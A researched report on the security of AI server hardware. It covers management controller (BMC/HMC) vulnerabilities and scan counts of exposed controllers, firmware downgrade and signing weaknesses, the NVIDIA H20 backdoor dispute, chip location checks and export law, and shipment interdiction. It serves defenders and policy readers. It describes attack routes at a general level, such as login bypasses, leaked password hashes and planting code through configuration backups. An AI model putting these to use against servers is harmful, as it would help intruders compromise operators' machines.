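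The most serious flaw was in the login code, which copied input into memory without checking its length. An attacker could use it to run their own code on the BMC without logging in. The firmware also encrypted user passwords but stored the keys beside them, and the time it took to answer a login attempt revealed whether the user name was valid.

None of these mistakes is unusual in old software written in C, but the team was surprised that the firmware lacked the standard protections that limit the damage. It did not block the execution of data on the stack, detect an overwritten stack, randomise the memory layout, restrict where a program may jump, or isolate its parts from one another. NVIDIA writes that exploiting the login flaw "was not difficult" without these protections. Desktop operating systems have had the first three for well over a decade. Their absence matters more than the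 count of 18 flaws, since a skilled team with enough time will find flaws in most firmware.

The team then used the BMC's remote keyboard and screen to change the start-up options and get a command line on the host without a password. Secure boot was off and the disk was unencrypted. The BMC could also write to the flash chip that holds the host's start-up settings, and the team confirmed that it could disable secure boot that way, so turning secure boot on would not have been enough. Disk encryption would have protected the data, at least until someone started the machine normally and unlocked the drive.

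NVIDIA reported the flaws to AMI, which patched them and coordinated fixes with its customers.

### The AMI flaw that attackers have used

NVIDIA had already fixed nine flaws in the AMI BMC firmware of its DGX servers in 2020, according to SecurityWeek's *NVIDIA Patches AMI BMC Vulnerabilities Impacting Several Major Vendors*. The worst, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10, was a set of login credentials built into the firmware. Another was that the firmware did not validate the public key it used to check update signatures. The researchers who found the flaws named twelve other manufacturers whose products also appeared vulnerable. All nine flaws affected the DGX-1 but only one affected the newer DGX A100, so the firmware had improved between generations. Vulners' *NVIDIA DGX Security Vulnerability* (2023) lists further DGX bulletins from August 2023 and January 2024. One of the flaws they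 cover, in the DGX H100's remote-screen feature, could leak session tokens to someone who had not logged in.

Criminals had put AMI's source code online after a ransomware attack on Gigabyte, one of its customers. Eclypsium learned of the leak in August 2022 and searched the code to find flaws before others did. In 2023 it published a flaw that let an attacker on the network pose as the server's host. The BMC accepted some requests without a password if they seemed to come from inside the server, but it judged this from information that the sender supplied. A developer feature that AMI had left on by default then let the attacker run code on the BMC.

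According to Eclypsium, an intruder with that control could restart servers endlessly while locking administrators out, use the remote screen to watch administrators work, or destroy hardware. Other researchers had already permanently disabled two Intel server processors by raising the voltage through the BMC.

While checking AMI's fix, Eclypsium's researchers found another way to bypass the login, according to GIXtools' *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns*. The new flaw, CVE-2024-54085, has the maximum severity score of 10. BeyondMachines' *Critical authentication bypass vulnerability in AMI MegaRAC BMC software* lists the HPE Cray XD670, an eight-GPU server for AI work, among the confirmed affected models.

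On 25 June 2025 CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets* (Goodin, 2025) reported that thousands of servers were at risk. Moore notes that this was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, twelve years after the US government's first alert about IPMI. The entry is good evidence that someone has attacked BMCs through this flaw, but it doesn't identify the victims, so outsiders can't tell whether any AI servers were attacked.

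### Moore's count of exposed controllers

Moore measured how many management devices anyone on the internet can reach. The scan began with 170,869 addresses from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and tried 63 ports on each. Of these, 126,151 hosts answered, and 83,659 of them were BMCs. Another 27,796 appeared to be honeypots, decoys set up to attract and study attackers. Moore skipped the security tests on the honeypots but included them in the totals. Without them, BMCs make up about 85% of the hosts that answered.

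IPMI responded on 40,634 hosts. Of these, 24,129 (59.4%) gave a password hash to a caller who had not logged in, 7,614 (18.7%) accepted a login with no user name, and 697 (1.7%) opened a session with no password. Operators can switch off the last two behaviours. Lava counted 36,872 exposed controllers, 24,650 of which gave out hashes. The two totals are close, but both projects relied on Shodan and could have missed the same machines. The share of hosts leaking a hash is less certain than the number, because a later comparison in Moore's talk gives 50,945 hosts responding to IPMI and 23,288 leaking a hash, or about 46%.

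That comparison also covers a sample of devices inside corporate networks:

| Measure | Public internet | Internal networks |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| BMCs | 82,455 | 130,430 |
| Answer IPMI | 50,945 | 72,996 |
| Give out a password hash | 23,288 (18.6%) | 61,817 (47.4%) |
| Need no login to exploit, counting older flaws only | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
| Need no login to exploit, counting Moore's findings | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |

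The internal sample contains no decoys. Removing the decoys from the internet figures would bring the last row to about 29% in both columns, but the gap in leaked hashes would remain. Operators seem to take less care with machines they believe outsiders can't reach.

Moore's own findings explain the jump between the last two rows. In July 2026 Moore collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, converted the machine code into something closer to source code, and had language models look for flaws in it. The work used 38 billion tokens, nearly all of them from models rereading stored material. Each lead was then checked by trying to refute it, and most leads were rejected. Moore also gave eight models the same piece of HPE firmware, with twelve tracked entries to find. All eight found six of them, but two appeared in only one model's results, which is a reason to run several models on the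 same code.

There were 123 confirmed findings across 31 vendors, including nine rated critical and 14 rated high. Most require a valid login to exploit. In four cases, involving three vendors' firmware, Moore could gain administrator access without a login. The physical tests covered nine servers from two vendors, so the findings for most vendors must have been confirmed using emulated firmware or the code itself.

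The size of the increase depends on what counted as easy to exploit before Moore's work. In the DEF CON version of the talk, which counts default and weak passwords, Moore gives a rise from 8% to 21% on the internet and from 12% to 30% inside companies. The final figures are close to those in the table, but the starting points are higher. Outsiders can't yet check much of this, because runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* holds back technical details until vendors have had time to respond. It names AMI, Dell, HPE, Supermicro and OpenBMC among the affected implementations.

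Moore's scan does not separate servers with AI accelerators from other servers. A company training frontier models probably isolates its controllers better than the owner of a neglected web server does. But AI servers use much of the same firmware, and Moore lists NVIDIA among the companies that build on OpenBMC.

### Evidence from AI clouds

Some evidence comes from AI data centres. Between April and July 2026, a team from the research firm SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters at 25 "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) lists open BMC networks among the ways the team could see information about other customers, but does not give the number of providers with this fault. The testers used known flaws and configuration checks, and reported everything they found to the providers, who fixed it.

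Nanos and colleagues also looked at NVIDIA's BlueField network cards, which contain a small Linux computer that a cloud company can use to keep its customers' traffic apart. In the card's default mode, an administrator of the host can reach that computer and replace its software. This default suits a host whose administrator is trusted, but in a GPU cloud the administrator is often the customer. The team checked only a handful of providers and found at least one host where the administrator had this access.

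Reinstalling the host does not clean the card, so one customer could leave something on it for the next customer. NVIDIA offers a "zero-trust" mode that blocks this. Nanos and colleagues also recommend that providers rewrite the card's software between customers.

Monitoring tools can also expose AI hardware, even if they give no control over it. NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter publishes readings such as GPU health and load for an operator's dashboards, and doesn't always require a password. In 2026 Lava used it to identify 32 B300 accelerators in China Telecom's network, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. US export rules bar the sale of these chips to China. Lava could not establish where the chips physically were or how they got there, and an address in a telecom company's network may belong to one of its customers.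 NVIDIA did not deny the finding but called such smuggling "a drop in the bucket".

Thirty-two chips would fill four eight-GPU servers. A thief could use the same leak that helped investigators to learn which addresses belong to valuable machines. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) records a flaw in the tool itself, with a severity of 8.2, that could let a caller without a password overload it and possibly obtain information.

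### The second controller on the GPU board

On NVIDIA's eight-GPU boards, the HGX management controller (HMC) monitors the GPUs and the switch chips between them and handles their firmware, roughly as the BMC does for the whole server. The server makers that buy these boards use different BMCs, and the HMC gives them all the same way to manage the board. Administrators normally reach the HMC through the BMC, which passes their requests over a link inside the chassis. NVIDIA's *Collateral References* lists the specification for managing the Hopper generation's board this way only by its number on NVIDIA's partner portal, so most of what outsiders know about the link comes from reports of its flaws.

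OpenCVE (2025) describes CVE-2024-0114 as a flaw in the Hopper HMC that could let a BMC administrator also become an HMC administrator, which could lead to code execution and data tampering. Its severity score is 8.1, and CISA found no exploitation. OpenCVE lists no fix, but an alert from the UAE Cyber Security Council lists firmware 1.6.0 as the first fixed version.

In September 2025 NVIDIA published CVE-2025-23337, a flaw with an almost identical description in its next generation of systems, which use GB200, GB300 and B300 chips. GCVE (2025) lists its severity as 6.7, lower than the Hopper flaw's, mainly because NVIDIA counted the step from BMC to HMC as crossing into a separately protected part of the system for Hopper but not for the later machines. The affected GB300 and B300 versions have numbers below 1.0, and NVIDIA labels the GB300 one a development release, so few customers may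 have run them. The records attribute both flaws to a wrong debug access level.

A successful attacker gains control of the part of the server that manages the accelerators. This does not by itself expose a model's weights, which pass between the GPUs and their memory without going through the HMC. NVIDIA rated the effect on confidentiality as low for Hopper and high for the later systems, but did not explain the difference.

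The rack-scale systems have even more controllers. Besides the BMC in each compute tray, Lenovo's *Management options* lists one for each switch tray in a GB300 rack and a separate controller for each power shelf. A standard rack of 72 GPUs has 18 compute trays and nine switch trays, so it has at least 27 BMCs.

### Trust on the management bus

An attacker can reach a BMC from the network or from the host, and Moore adds a third route, through a component on the server's internal management bus. When the BMC queries the network cards, power supplies and GPUs over MCTP, the message format they share, each one replies with a description of itself. The basic exchange does not prove that a reply comes from a genuine part, so the BMC in effect accepts a component because it is attached.

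The replies can also corrupt the BMC's memory. Each part reports the length of its description and the number of items in it, and Moore found BMC code that used these numbers without checking them. A false number can make the BMC write past the end of the memory it has set aside. In the firmware-update code, this error occurs before the signature check, so signing does not prevent it.

This can happen without anyone opening the case. If an attacker remotely takes over a network card whose own firmware is flawed, that card has the same position on the bus as a counterfeit one installed by hand. A second-hand part could also arrive already altered.

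In both the AMI login flaw and the open channel from the host, the BMC grants access because of where a message seems to come from. For components, the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard, can remedy this by letting a part prove its identity with a key that its maker has certified. This helps only if the BMC requires the proof and rejects parts that can't supply it. Even then, a genuine part can run flawed firmware.

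### What the defences leave open

Moving BMCs to a separate management network gives the most protection for the least effort, and NVIDIA, Eclypsium and runZero all recommend it. In 2023 CISA ordered US federal agencies to take management interfaces off the internet or put an access-control system in front of them. A separate network keeps outsiders away from the BMCs, but an intruder who takes over one can use it to attack the others on that network. Moore therefore suggests a separate virtual network for each device where practical, and dedicated management ports instead of shared ones. The host can still reach its BMC unless the operator disables that channel too, which removes a convenient way for staff to update the controller from the operating system.

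Operators who turn IPMI off and use only Redfish avoid IPMI's password hash leak and, by Moore's estimate, most of the known weaknesses. But Redfish has flaws too, and CVE-2024-54085 was one. If operators must keep IPMI, a long random password makes the hash nearly useless to an attacker, and an unusual user name makes it harder to obtain.

Signed firmware should keep an intruder from installing a permanent implant if the signature check is sound. Ars Technica's *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* reports two flaws from 2025 that allowed altered firmware onto Supermicro's BMCs despite the checks. Binarly, a security firm, found them after Supermicro had patched a similar flaw, and named AI data centres among the places at risk. Moore sometimes got past newer protections by installing an older release that still had a valid signature, which rollback protection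 would prevent. On several generations of one vendor's controllers, Moore could also plant code through an unsigned configuration backup, and resetting the controller did not remove it.

Patching is slow because a fix from a supplier such as AMI has to pass through the server maker before an operator can install it, and operators then delay installing it. HPE had fixed the flaw behind iLOBleed four years before the attacks, but the victims had not installed the update. New firmware also leaves old passwords in place. Moore found 694 HPE servers still using their factory password, and 269 of them were running the last firmware that HPE released for that generation.

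NVIDIA advises operators to log changes to a BMC's firmware, settings and logins. These logs can't show that a hash was stolen, because the theft involves no login. An intruder with full control of a BMC can also falsify what it reports, and commands typed through its remote keyboard look to the host like an administrator's. Evidence from outside the BMC is harder to fake, such as a network record of one controller contacting others for no good reason. The B300's external root of trust can also reject altered firmware when the BMC starts, but it may not detect code that is stored in the settings or runs only in memory.

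## Secret interfaces, vendor control and the charge of a backdoor

Outsiders usually cannot check what a vendor's debug levels and diagnostic commands allow, because the vendor keeps the documentation secret. Some engineers see this secrecy as protection against attackers. Critics suspect that vendors have kept hidden access for themselves or their governments, and in 2025 China's cyberspace regulator raised that suspicion directly with NVIDIA.

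### The argument from secrecy

The case for a proprietary interface has three premises:

1. Attackers need an interface's specification, and tools that work with it, before they can attack it.
2. The vendor can keep both from them.
3. Secrecy hinders attackers more than it hinders the people who defend and audit the machine.

If all three are true, the interface is safer with its documents locked away.

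A thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, contains a reasonable version of this argument. Protected PCIe is a confidential computing mode for servers with several GPUs. It leaves data unencrypted on NVLink, NVIDIA's proprietary connection between GPUs, and a user asked whether someone with physical access could read the data there. The answer was that they could, with some difficulty. A protocol analyser, which records and decodes traffic on a connection, may be hard to get for NVLink because NVLink is proprietary. The attacker would probably have to alter the circuit board to attach one, and attaching it might slow the link or corrupt data, which the customer could notice.

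NVLink is a data port, not a maintenance interface, but a vendor could make the same argument about a secret set of diagnostic commands. The person who replied made only a modest claim for secrecy, assuming that NVLink analysers are scarcer than PCIe ones. They also acknowledged that the mode gives up some security for performance because customers wanted it. Even if NVIDIA published the whole specification, an attacker would still have to alter the board without disturbing the signal, since a fast connection on a crowded board is hard to tap whatever protocol it uses.

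How much secrecy helps depends on how many machines the attacker targets and how valuable they are. Let F be the cost of developing an attack and v the cost of carrying it out on one machine, so that attacking n machines costs F + nv. A secret specification raises F. A secret key that differs from chip to chip raises v, because the attacker has to recover each chip's key separately. A thief at a repair depot who wants one board may give up if F is high. A state can spread F over many targets, or spend it on a single server that holds a valuable enough model.

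States are also the attackers most likely to get hold of the documents and tools. The factories that assemble and test NVIDIA's boards have to check the links on them, so several companies in several countries probably have suitable instruments. A state could steal one, recruit someone who uses one, or build its own. Secrets also get out by accident, as AMI's source code did when criminals attacked one of its customers.

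Reverse engineering, which means working out a product's design without its documents, is also getting cheaper. Moore's 2026 project used language models to examine firmware from 40 vendors. Firmware is an easier target than an electrical link because anyone with a copy can analyse it on an ordinary computer. As costs fall, reverse engineers will therefore probably uncover secret command sets sooner than NVLink's signals.

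Secrecy, meanwhile, makes defenders' daily work harder. An operator cannot write an alarm for a command it has never heard of, and without the details an auditor cannot judge whether a vendor has rated a flaw correctly, as with the debug level on NVIDIA's LS10 switch chip. The forum user could ask about NVLink only because NVIDIA's release notes state that the traffic is unencrypted. Customers can use that disclosure to decide how well to guard the server room.

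### Operation Triangulation

Apple's phone chips provide the best-documented test of the argument. In *Operation Triangulation*, Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) of the Russian security company Kaspersky describe an attack on iPhones belonging to the company's researchers. The attack began with an iMessage attachment that the phone processed without showing its user anything, and it combined four flaws that had no fix at the time. After gaining the ability to read and write the phone's memory, the attackers also got past a hardware protection that recent iPhones have around the most sensitive part of the operating system's memory.

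They did so through hardware registers, the storage locations that software uses to control hardware. Apple had not documented these registers, and its firmware did not use them. Writing to them in the right way changed memory and bypassed the protection. The exploit worked on five generations of Apple's phone chips, A12 to A16, and Larin found the same feature in the M1 chip used in Macs. Apple responded by making the operating system refuse access to the registers' addresses.

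The attackers did need the specification, as the argument from secrecy supposes. The registers accepted a write only if it included a correct check value, computed from a table that Larin could not find in any published software. The check kept out only people who did not know how to compute this value. Within two weeks of Kaspersky's publication, the hardware hacker Hector Martin worked out that the check value, which had first looked like a weak lock, was an error-correcting code, which memory uses to catch its own mistakes. The feature was therefore probably a way for engineers to test the processor's cache, its fast internal memory.

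Nobody outside the attack knows how the attackers learned it. They could have experimented, though they would have had to work out many unknowns at once. Apple could also have revealed the details by mistake. Larin had earlier broken into PlayStation Blu-ray drives through registers that Sony's newer firmware no longer used, after learning from older firmware how they worked.

The lack of documentation made the Kaspersky investigators' work harder. Larin searched Apple's device files, its public source code, the operating system and the firmware of nearby components, and found no reference to the registers. Even after the fix, Apple gave the blocked regions obscure labels, although the regions around them had meaningful names. An outside auditor with a list of the chip's test features could have asked years earlier why they still worked on customers' phones.

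Larin and colleagues conclude that "sooner or later, all secrets are revealed". One case cannot support that, because the public hears only about the secrets that attackers uncover. The attack chain was also the most sophisticated the three had seen, so the secrecy may have kept out less capable attackers. But the people most likely to steal a frontier model's weights resemble these attackers more than they resemble ordinary criminals. Apple's repair also suggests that secrecy was not enough. It was an access rule, which works just as well against someone who knows the registers.

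A vendor can keep a specification private and still design the interface as though attackers had read it. Cryptographers have worked this way since the nineteenth century, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything except the key. Caliptra's signed unlock meets this standard. CHIPS Alliance publishes every step, but an attacker still needs the private keys.

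### What makes a function a backdoor

A second argument starts from distrust of vendors. If a vendor can invoke a function in a machine it has sold, it has power over that machine. The owner cannot control when the vendor, a government pressuring the vendor, or a thief with the vendor's keys uses that power. Any such function is therefore a backdoor, whatever the vendor built it for.

One good point in this is that a capability remains when intentions change. *This Chip will Self-Destruct* (Kellerman, 2025), a critical essay on US plans to control AI chips, compares them with the F-35 fighter. The United States could withhold the maintenance, software updates and intelligence data that its allies' aircraft depend on, though rumours that it could switch the aircraft off were false.

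Any company that signs firmware could sign a version that disables the device. If that power counted as a backdoor, every machine with signed updates would have one, and the word would no longer distinguish a normal server from a sabotaged one. Whether the vendor can act alone matters much more. NVIDIA could write a harmful update for the DGX B300, but the operator decides whether to install it.

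A backdoor is more usefully defined as a function that someone deliberately built to get past a device's protections, that the owner does not know about, and that someone else can use without the owner's permission. The table compares backdoors with functions that people often mistake for them.

| Kind of function | Did someone build it to get past the protections? | Does the owner know? | Who decides when to use it? | Example |
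|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw | No | Only after someone reports it | Whoever finds it | The faulty login check in AMI's BMC firmware |
| Disclosed maintenance feature | Yes, for repairs | Yes | The vendor, once the owner hands over the part | Caliptra's signed unlock |
| Owner-controlled feature | Yes, for the owner's use | Yes | The owner | A BMC's remote console |
| Imposed control | Yes | Yes | A vendor or government, even if the owner objects | The Clipper Chip |
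| Backdoor | Yes | No | Someone other than the owner | A hidden master password |

The Clipper Chip, a US government encryption chip from 1993, had an escrow system through which the government could obtain the keys to users' communications. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* treats it as the classic backdoor, and people commonly call it one. However, the government announced it openly, so buyers could refuse it, which they cannot do with a secret function. Imposed controls do share one danger with backdoors, because a single set of keys opens many devices and the owners cannot protect themselves if somebody steals the keys.

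Purpose is the hardest part to establish. The login credentials that researchers found in AMI's older firmware could have been a developer's shortcut or something worse, and an intruder could use them equally well either way. Apple's registers look like a backdoor if one considers only disclosure and authorisation, and some readers of Kaspersky's report drew that conclusion. Larin and colleagues thought that Apple had probably meant the feature for testing or included it by mistake. Apple's intent made no difference to the people whose phones the attackers took over, but intent does affect what to expect next, because a company will close a test feature it forgot about but may move a backdoor it planted.

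### The H20 dispute

NVIDIA designed the H20 accelerator for sale in China within US export limits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA executives in the summer of 2025 over possible "tracking and positioning" functions in the chip.

Beijing had grounds for asking. That May, members of the US Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require AI chips sold abroad to have some form of location check. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had gone further, proposing in a paper on AI and national security, quoted by Kellerman, that a chip in an unauthorised place could "automatically deactivate or limit its functionality". A US company also has to obey US law, and Chinese operators cannot inspect all the firmware on the GPUs they buy. Larin and colleagues had shown that a widely sold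 American chip could contain a powerful function that its users knew nothing about.

There was even evidence that such chips could take part in location checks. According to Kellerman, a start-up programmed an NVIDIA H100, which belongs to the same generation as the H20, to exchange messages with Google data centres around the world. The message delays showed the chip's location to within 500 km. But the start-up was running its own software on hardware it controlled, so the test is evidence that an H20 could answer a location check if its operator wanted it to, but gives little indication of whether the chip reports its position unasked.

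NVIDIA answered in English and Chinese. Its strongest argument is that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers", because whoever found or stole the trigger could use it against hospitals, air-traffic systems and everyone else who relies on NVIDIA's chips. The company also rejected a comparison with the features that let people find or wipe a lost phone, because those are optional software that the user controls. It later told Wccftech that no feature in its GPUs lets NVIDIA "or a remote actor" disable them.

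The accusation is true only if the H20 contains a deliberate, hidden function that someone could use without the owner's involvement. Tom's Hardware describes the regulator's concerns and TRT World describes its questions, but neither reports a technical finding. Chinese laboratories have the chips and the skill to take them apart, and demonstrating such a function would be a major victory for Beijing. NVIDIA would also risk its business in every other country by hiding one. The accusation is therefore unproven and probably false. NVIDIA's denial does not settle the matter, because outsiders cannot check it and it covers only functions the company built on purpose. An intruder who exploits a flaw in a management controller could disable a server that has no kill switch.

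### Checking location by delay

The location checks now under discussion depend on the speed of light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the landmark measures how long the round trip took. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most about 100t km away.

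Suppose an exporter declares Singapore as a chip's destination, and the buyer moves the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A landmark in Singapore would wait at least 26 milliseconds for the chip's answer, whereas a chip in a local data centre might need only a few. The smuggler can add delay but not remove it, so the chip can never seem nearer to the landmark than it is. The signature stops a computer beside the landmark from answering on the chip's behalf. However, the method cannot distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru, just across the border.

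A smuggler could also keep the chip off the internet, but the landmark would then get no reply, which would give investigators a reason to visit. A more capable smuggler might extract the chip's signing key, as researchers have done with the confidential computing hardware in some server processors, and use it to answer the landmark from a location of their choice.

By December 2025, NVIDIA had privately demonstrated software that estimates a GPU's location from communication delays to NVIDIA's servers, according to TRT World. That month it publicly announced an optional monitoring service that customers would install themselves. The company said the service could read a GPU's condition but not change its settings, and repeated that its GPUs have no tracking hardware. The service is now generally available as Fleet Intelligence.

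Customers can read the source code of the agent, the part of Fleet Intelligence that runs on their servers, and see what it would send. Attestation requires more trust in NVIDIA. According to the company, the GPU signs its report with a key that goes back to NVIDIA's root of trust, and an NVIDIA service compares the report with reference values that NVIDIA produced along with the firmware. A match is good evidence that nobody else has altered the firmware, but it can't reveal a function that NVIDIA itself put there, because the reference values would include it. This attestation covers the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but not the H20's.

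On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they can verify the identity and location of their products for US export-control audits. The software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. For these neoclouds, it is no longer the kind of optional tool that NVIDIA defended in 2025. NVIDIA still discloses the service and says it cannot disable anything, which makes it an imposed control rather than a backdoor. The control is mild, since a customer that objects can buy other chips, or stop running the agent and answer for the missing reports.

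### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon extend such checks to most exports of advanced AI chips. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced the House bill in May 2025, and a House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed agreed to put the bill into the final version of the annual defence act, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass that act, as it has done every year for half a century.

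The bill is more flexible than its opponents sometimes suggest. It directs the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that tracks the location of exported chips or monitors the inventory. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several that would qualify, including on-site audits, certificates from US-headquartered companies that control the chips, and checks by landmark servers, so an exporter might comply without changing the chip. Companies would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

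The sponsors' best argument is that the current rules fail after the sale. A chip can leave the United States legally and reach China through a third country, and US prosecutors have charged smuggling rings over more than $160 million of NVIDIA processors. The export-control agency cannot visit every data centre. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, adds that location checks would let the government approve more exports, because officials who can verify where chips are have less reason to refuse a licence.

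Support grew in November 2026 after reports about the relationship between NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and an executive of Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed over suspected smuggling to China. The company says it follows export law.

Chipmakers have objected mainly on grounds of feasibility and trade. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, recalls NVIDIA's representatives answering, in effect, that of course they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not comment, but its later decision to impose Fleet Intelligence makes the claim of infeasibility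 hard to maintain. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports that industry executives also warn that compulsory tracking would scare off foreign buyers. That fear is harder to dismiss, because it depends on how buyers feel about American control and not on what the mechanism can do.

Kellerman objects that US companies would hold the location data, the government could demand it by subpoena, and every country that buys the chips would depend on American restraint. The bill's supporters answer that it rules out anything worse. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing (a limit on where the chip will run). A company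 could still add a kill switch voluntarily, or a later Congress could demand one.

Foster intends to propose something close to that in 2027. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), the bill would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. Whoever issued the licences could then disable chips by refusing to renew their licences. The rule would be public, so it would not be a backdoor by the definition above, but it would be a much stronger imposed control than a location check. The bill makes Beijing's suspicion about American plans look more reasonable, though not its suspicion about the H20.

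Researchers who study how chips could help enforce rules on AI have a serious reply. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare advanced chips to weapons materials, for which governments already accept inspection and accounting. A signed location report is less intrusive than an inspector in the server room because it reveals only roughly where a chip is, not what work it does. Security specialists told TRT World that engineers can build such a check without weakening the chip or exposing customers' data. The case for automatic shutdown is weaker because a false reading could turn off a data centre and do a great deal of damage, and an attacker could try to cause one on purpose. A false reading that raises an alarm only leads to a phone call or a visit.

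### What could settle an accusation

An accuser needs only one repeatable demonstration to prove that a backdoor exists, such as a chip sending out its position with no monitoring software installed. The vendor cannot prove by testing that there is no backdoor, because a hidden function can wait for a signal that the testers never send, so it can only make one harder to hide.

Publishing specifications is the easiest first step. If NVIDIA listed every command its GPU firmware accepts and what each debug level allows, an undocumented function would itself be evidence against the company. At present, a researcher who finds one cannot tell whether it is unusual. Publication would give attackers some help, but little to those who could have obtained the documents anyway. A dishonest vendor could leave a backdoor off the list, so someone would still have to check the product against it.

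Independent firmware review can do part of that. Reviewers need the source code and a build process that always turns the same source into an identical file, so they can confirm that the code they read is the code on the chip. China could name its own reviewers, and NVIDIA could have them work in a controlled room if it wanted to protect its designs. Without source code, reviewers can still analyse the firmware file, but they will miss more. Firmware review also won't detect devices that someone else adds to a machine, such as a tracker hidden in a shipment.

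Owner-held keys would do most to limit what a vendor can do after the sale. If a chip runs new firmware only when both the vendor and the owner have signed it, the vendor cannot change the chip's behaviour alone, even under a government order. Caliptra's design already provides for an owner's signature beside the maker's. However, if the owner loses the key, the chip could be unable to accept a security fix. A second signature also does not protect against a function built into the silicon before the sale. A firmware review might not reveal such a function, since none of the firmware that Larin searched used Apple's registers.

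## Tampering in transit: cases and likelihood

Tampering in transit happens between one trusted party and the next, and the vendor may never learn of it. It usually affects a few chosen machines, whereas a function that a vendor hides in a chip is in every unit of that model. NIST's *Threat Category*, an entry in a catalogue of threats, describes an adversary who intercepts a component between supplier and buyer to substitute or manipulate it, so swapping a genuine module for an altered one also counts as tampering in transit.

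Interdiction means intercepting a shipment to alter it and send it on. A warehouse worker who swaps a module while the crate waits on its normal route has tampered in transit but has not interdicted the shipment. Microsoft (2020) contrasts interdiction with seeding, in which the attacker has the hardware altered at the factory, and says that tampering with hardware is not easy for attackers.

| Event | What happens | Altered machine? | Who ends up with it? |
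|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering in transit | Someone changes a genuine machine between two trusted parties | Yes | The intended buyer |
| Insertion at the factory | A worker or supplier builds the change in | Yes | Whoever buys that unit |
| Counterfeiting | A seller passes off an imitation or a worn-out part as genuine | There is no genuine machine to alter | The deceived buyer |
| Theft | Someone takes the machine and keeps or sells it | Not usually | The thief or a customer of the thief |
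| Diversion | A buyer or broker sends the machine somewhere other than the declared destination | Not usually | An undeclared user |

### Where custody is weakest

A chain-of-custody record depends on the honesty and care of everyone who adds to it, and it is least reliable where goods stop or change hands. According to Overhaul's *Building the future of AI with AI hardware security*, AI server shipments are often most vulnerable while waiting during transfers and in staging areas near the destination. Overhaul sells freight security and focuses mainly on losses, but a tamperer needs a stationary crate even more than a thief does, because tampering takes time and the crate must then be returned to the shipment.

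Customs is a special case because officers may lawfully open a crate without the buyer's consent. If a state's customs service helps with the tampering, a broken seal and a two-day delay can be explained as a lawful inspection.

Resale adds handlers the manufacturer may not know about. According to court documents described by The Wire China, a company bought 60 boards for NVIDIA's H100 accelerators from Lenovo in October 2024 for $10.8 million, telling Lenovo's compliance staff that the GPUs were for a user in the United States. A courier then collected them in North Carolina, took them to New York, and flew them to Singapore and on to Hong Kong. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reports that US prosecutors describe a "rotating cast" of brokers in another alleged scheme. A buyer at the end of such a chain cannot easily make up for the missing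 history by inspecting the goods. River Loop Security (2018), a security firm, argues that once a device reaches distribution, neither its maker nor its buyer can do much to check that it still matches the original design.

### The NSA's intercepted parcels

The best-documented case of interdiction involves the US National Security Agency (NSA). In December 2013 the German magazine Der Spiegel reported, citing internal documents, that the agency's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, intercepted computer deliveries (summarised in Associated Press, 2013). In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA article from June 2010, and Der Spiegel released a fuller version in January 2015.

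*Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an NSA article by the head of the agency's Access and Target Development branch, describes how staff redirected shipments of routers, servers and other network devices to a secret location. (SIGINT is signals intelligence.) There they installed beacon implants, which contact the agency once the device is running, then repacked the devices and put them back in transit. According to Dark Reading's *NSA Reportedly Adds Backdoors To US-Made Routers*, Greenwald added that the NSA resealed the boxes with a factory seal.

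One implant went into equipment bound for Syria's state telecommunications company. It took several months to make contact. The agency then found that the country's mobile phone network used the same equipment, and was able to collect call records and subscribers' locations.

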